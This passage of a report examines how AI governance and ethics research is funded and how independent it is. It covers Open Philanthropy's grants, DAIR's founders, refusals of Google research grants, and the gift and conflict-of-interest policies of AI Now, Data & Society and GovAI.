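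There is little sign that company funding discouraged philanthropic giving. The Partnership on AI and DeepMind's ethics unit both existed before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET. Open Philanthropy then made more governance grants in 2020 than in the previous five years combined, and promised CSET another $46.9 million in 2021. Giving might have grown even faster without the companies, but Open Philanthropy is unlikely to have spent so much if it thought they were already meeting the need.

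Open Philanthropy used the same sentence to explain its grants to CSET and OpenAI, describing itself as well placed to reduce risks because it was separate from academia, industry and government. It did not say that it was stepping in to counter the companies.

Other foundations did give money because of a company's conduct. On 2 December 2021, a year after leaving Google, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) lists the institute's funders as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. MacArthur's president called for research "free from corporate constraints", although MacArthur and Ford were also supporting the Partnership on AI. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021) reports that the institute had raised $3.7 million. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI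 less than that up to July 2022.

But DAIR studied present harms. One of its projects used aerial images to examine how vacant land in a poor, crowded area had become housing for the wealthy. Google's treatment of Gebru therefore led to new independent funding for AI ethics but, as far as anyone can tell, none for research on catastrophic risk.

Gebru thought foundation money was tied to the industry too. She wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also control big philanthropy, and that antagonising a possible funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. DAIR planned to earn more of its income from consulting. Her point applies to much of the independent money in this field, since Moskovitz, Tallinn and Omidyar all made their fortunes in technology.

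### Institutes that refused company money

Refusals were rare, and most of the known sums were small. Luke Stark turned down $60,000 from Google in March 2021. Google said he was the first person in 15 years to reject one of its research grants, of which it had awarded at least 6,500, according to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*. He had planned to study how companies introduce AI that detects emotions. His department had enough money without the award, so he gave up extra research funds but not his livelihood. Google's count leaves out people who stop applying, such as Vijay Chidambaram of the University of Texas, who had received $30,000 in 2018 and said he would take no more.

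Groups with smaller budgets may have felt the loss more. Three organisations that support underrepresented researchers rejected Google's money that spring, the first time any of them had turned down a corporate sponsor. The Next Web (2021) reported that Google had given one of them, Queer in AI, $20,000 the previous year, and another, Widening NLP, $15,000.

The AI Now Institute once relied on company money. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a partisan profile that cites the institute's own funding page, names Microsoft Research and DeepMind as past funders. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) lists Google and Microsoft Research among the affiliations of the institute's two founders. Since mid-2022 the institute has operated independently and taken no money from corporate donors, including the technology companies it examines.

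AI Now has not published how much refusing company money cost it. It could turn to foundations, which had backed it from the start. Data & Society (2017) lists it among the first nine recipients of the MIT and Harvard fund. The institute says its foundation grants generally support its broad goals rather than particular projects. It survived the refusal and was still publishing and testifying to public bodies in late 2026.

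Data & Society, a New York research institute that began in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft, chose a less absolute rule. Under a policy it introduced in January 2020, it examines each donor's conduct, values and conditions. It refuses money that might make people doubt its independence, according to its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). This keeps more funding available, but it requires staff who need the money to judge whether it would compromise them.

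GovAI does not accept donations from for-profit organisations, according to its *Conflict of Interest*. No public record shows it turning down a company grant, so the rule may not have lost it any money. But the rule did make GovAI rely more on Open Philanthropy, which supplied most of its funding. The rule describes only what GovAI does "currently". A reader of its first announcement wanted a permanent ban, because researchers who hope for a company's money next year might avoid criticising it this year.

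GovAI's rule covers gifts but not its leaders' jobs at AI companies. Dafoe chaired its advisory board while running a team at DeepMind, and Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* still lists him as a board member and as working at Google DeepMind. The same reader asked whether GovAI would go on studying regulation when one of its leaders worked for a company that regulation could hurt. GovAI replied that it would, and added that it had seldom judged in its past policy work whether there should be more or less regulation, so its caution on that question predated Dafoe's new job.

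Under GovAI's rules, anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest must stay out of the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict must not offer an opinion. Dafoe would have to step aside, for example, if GovAI ranked AI companies by how responsibly they behave. In 2023, GovAI's Markus Anderljung was first author of a paper proposing registration and possible licences for the most capable models. GovAI's link to DeepMind evidently did not stop its staff from proposing rules that would bind the company. But the paper's co-authors included people from DeepMind and OpenAI, among them Joslyn Barnhart, who had been on GovAI's core team at its relaunch and was at DeepMind by then.
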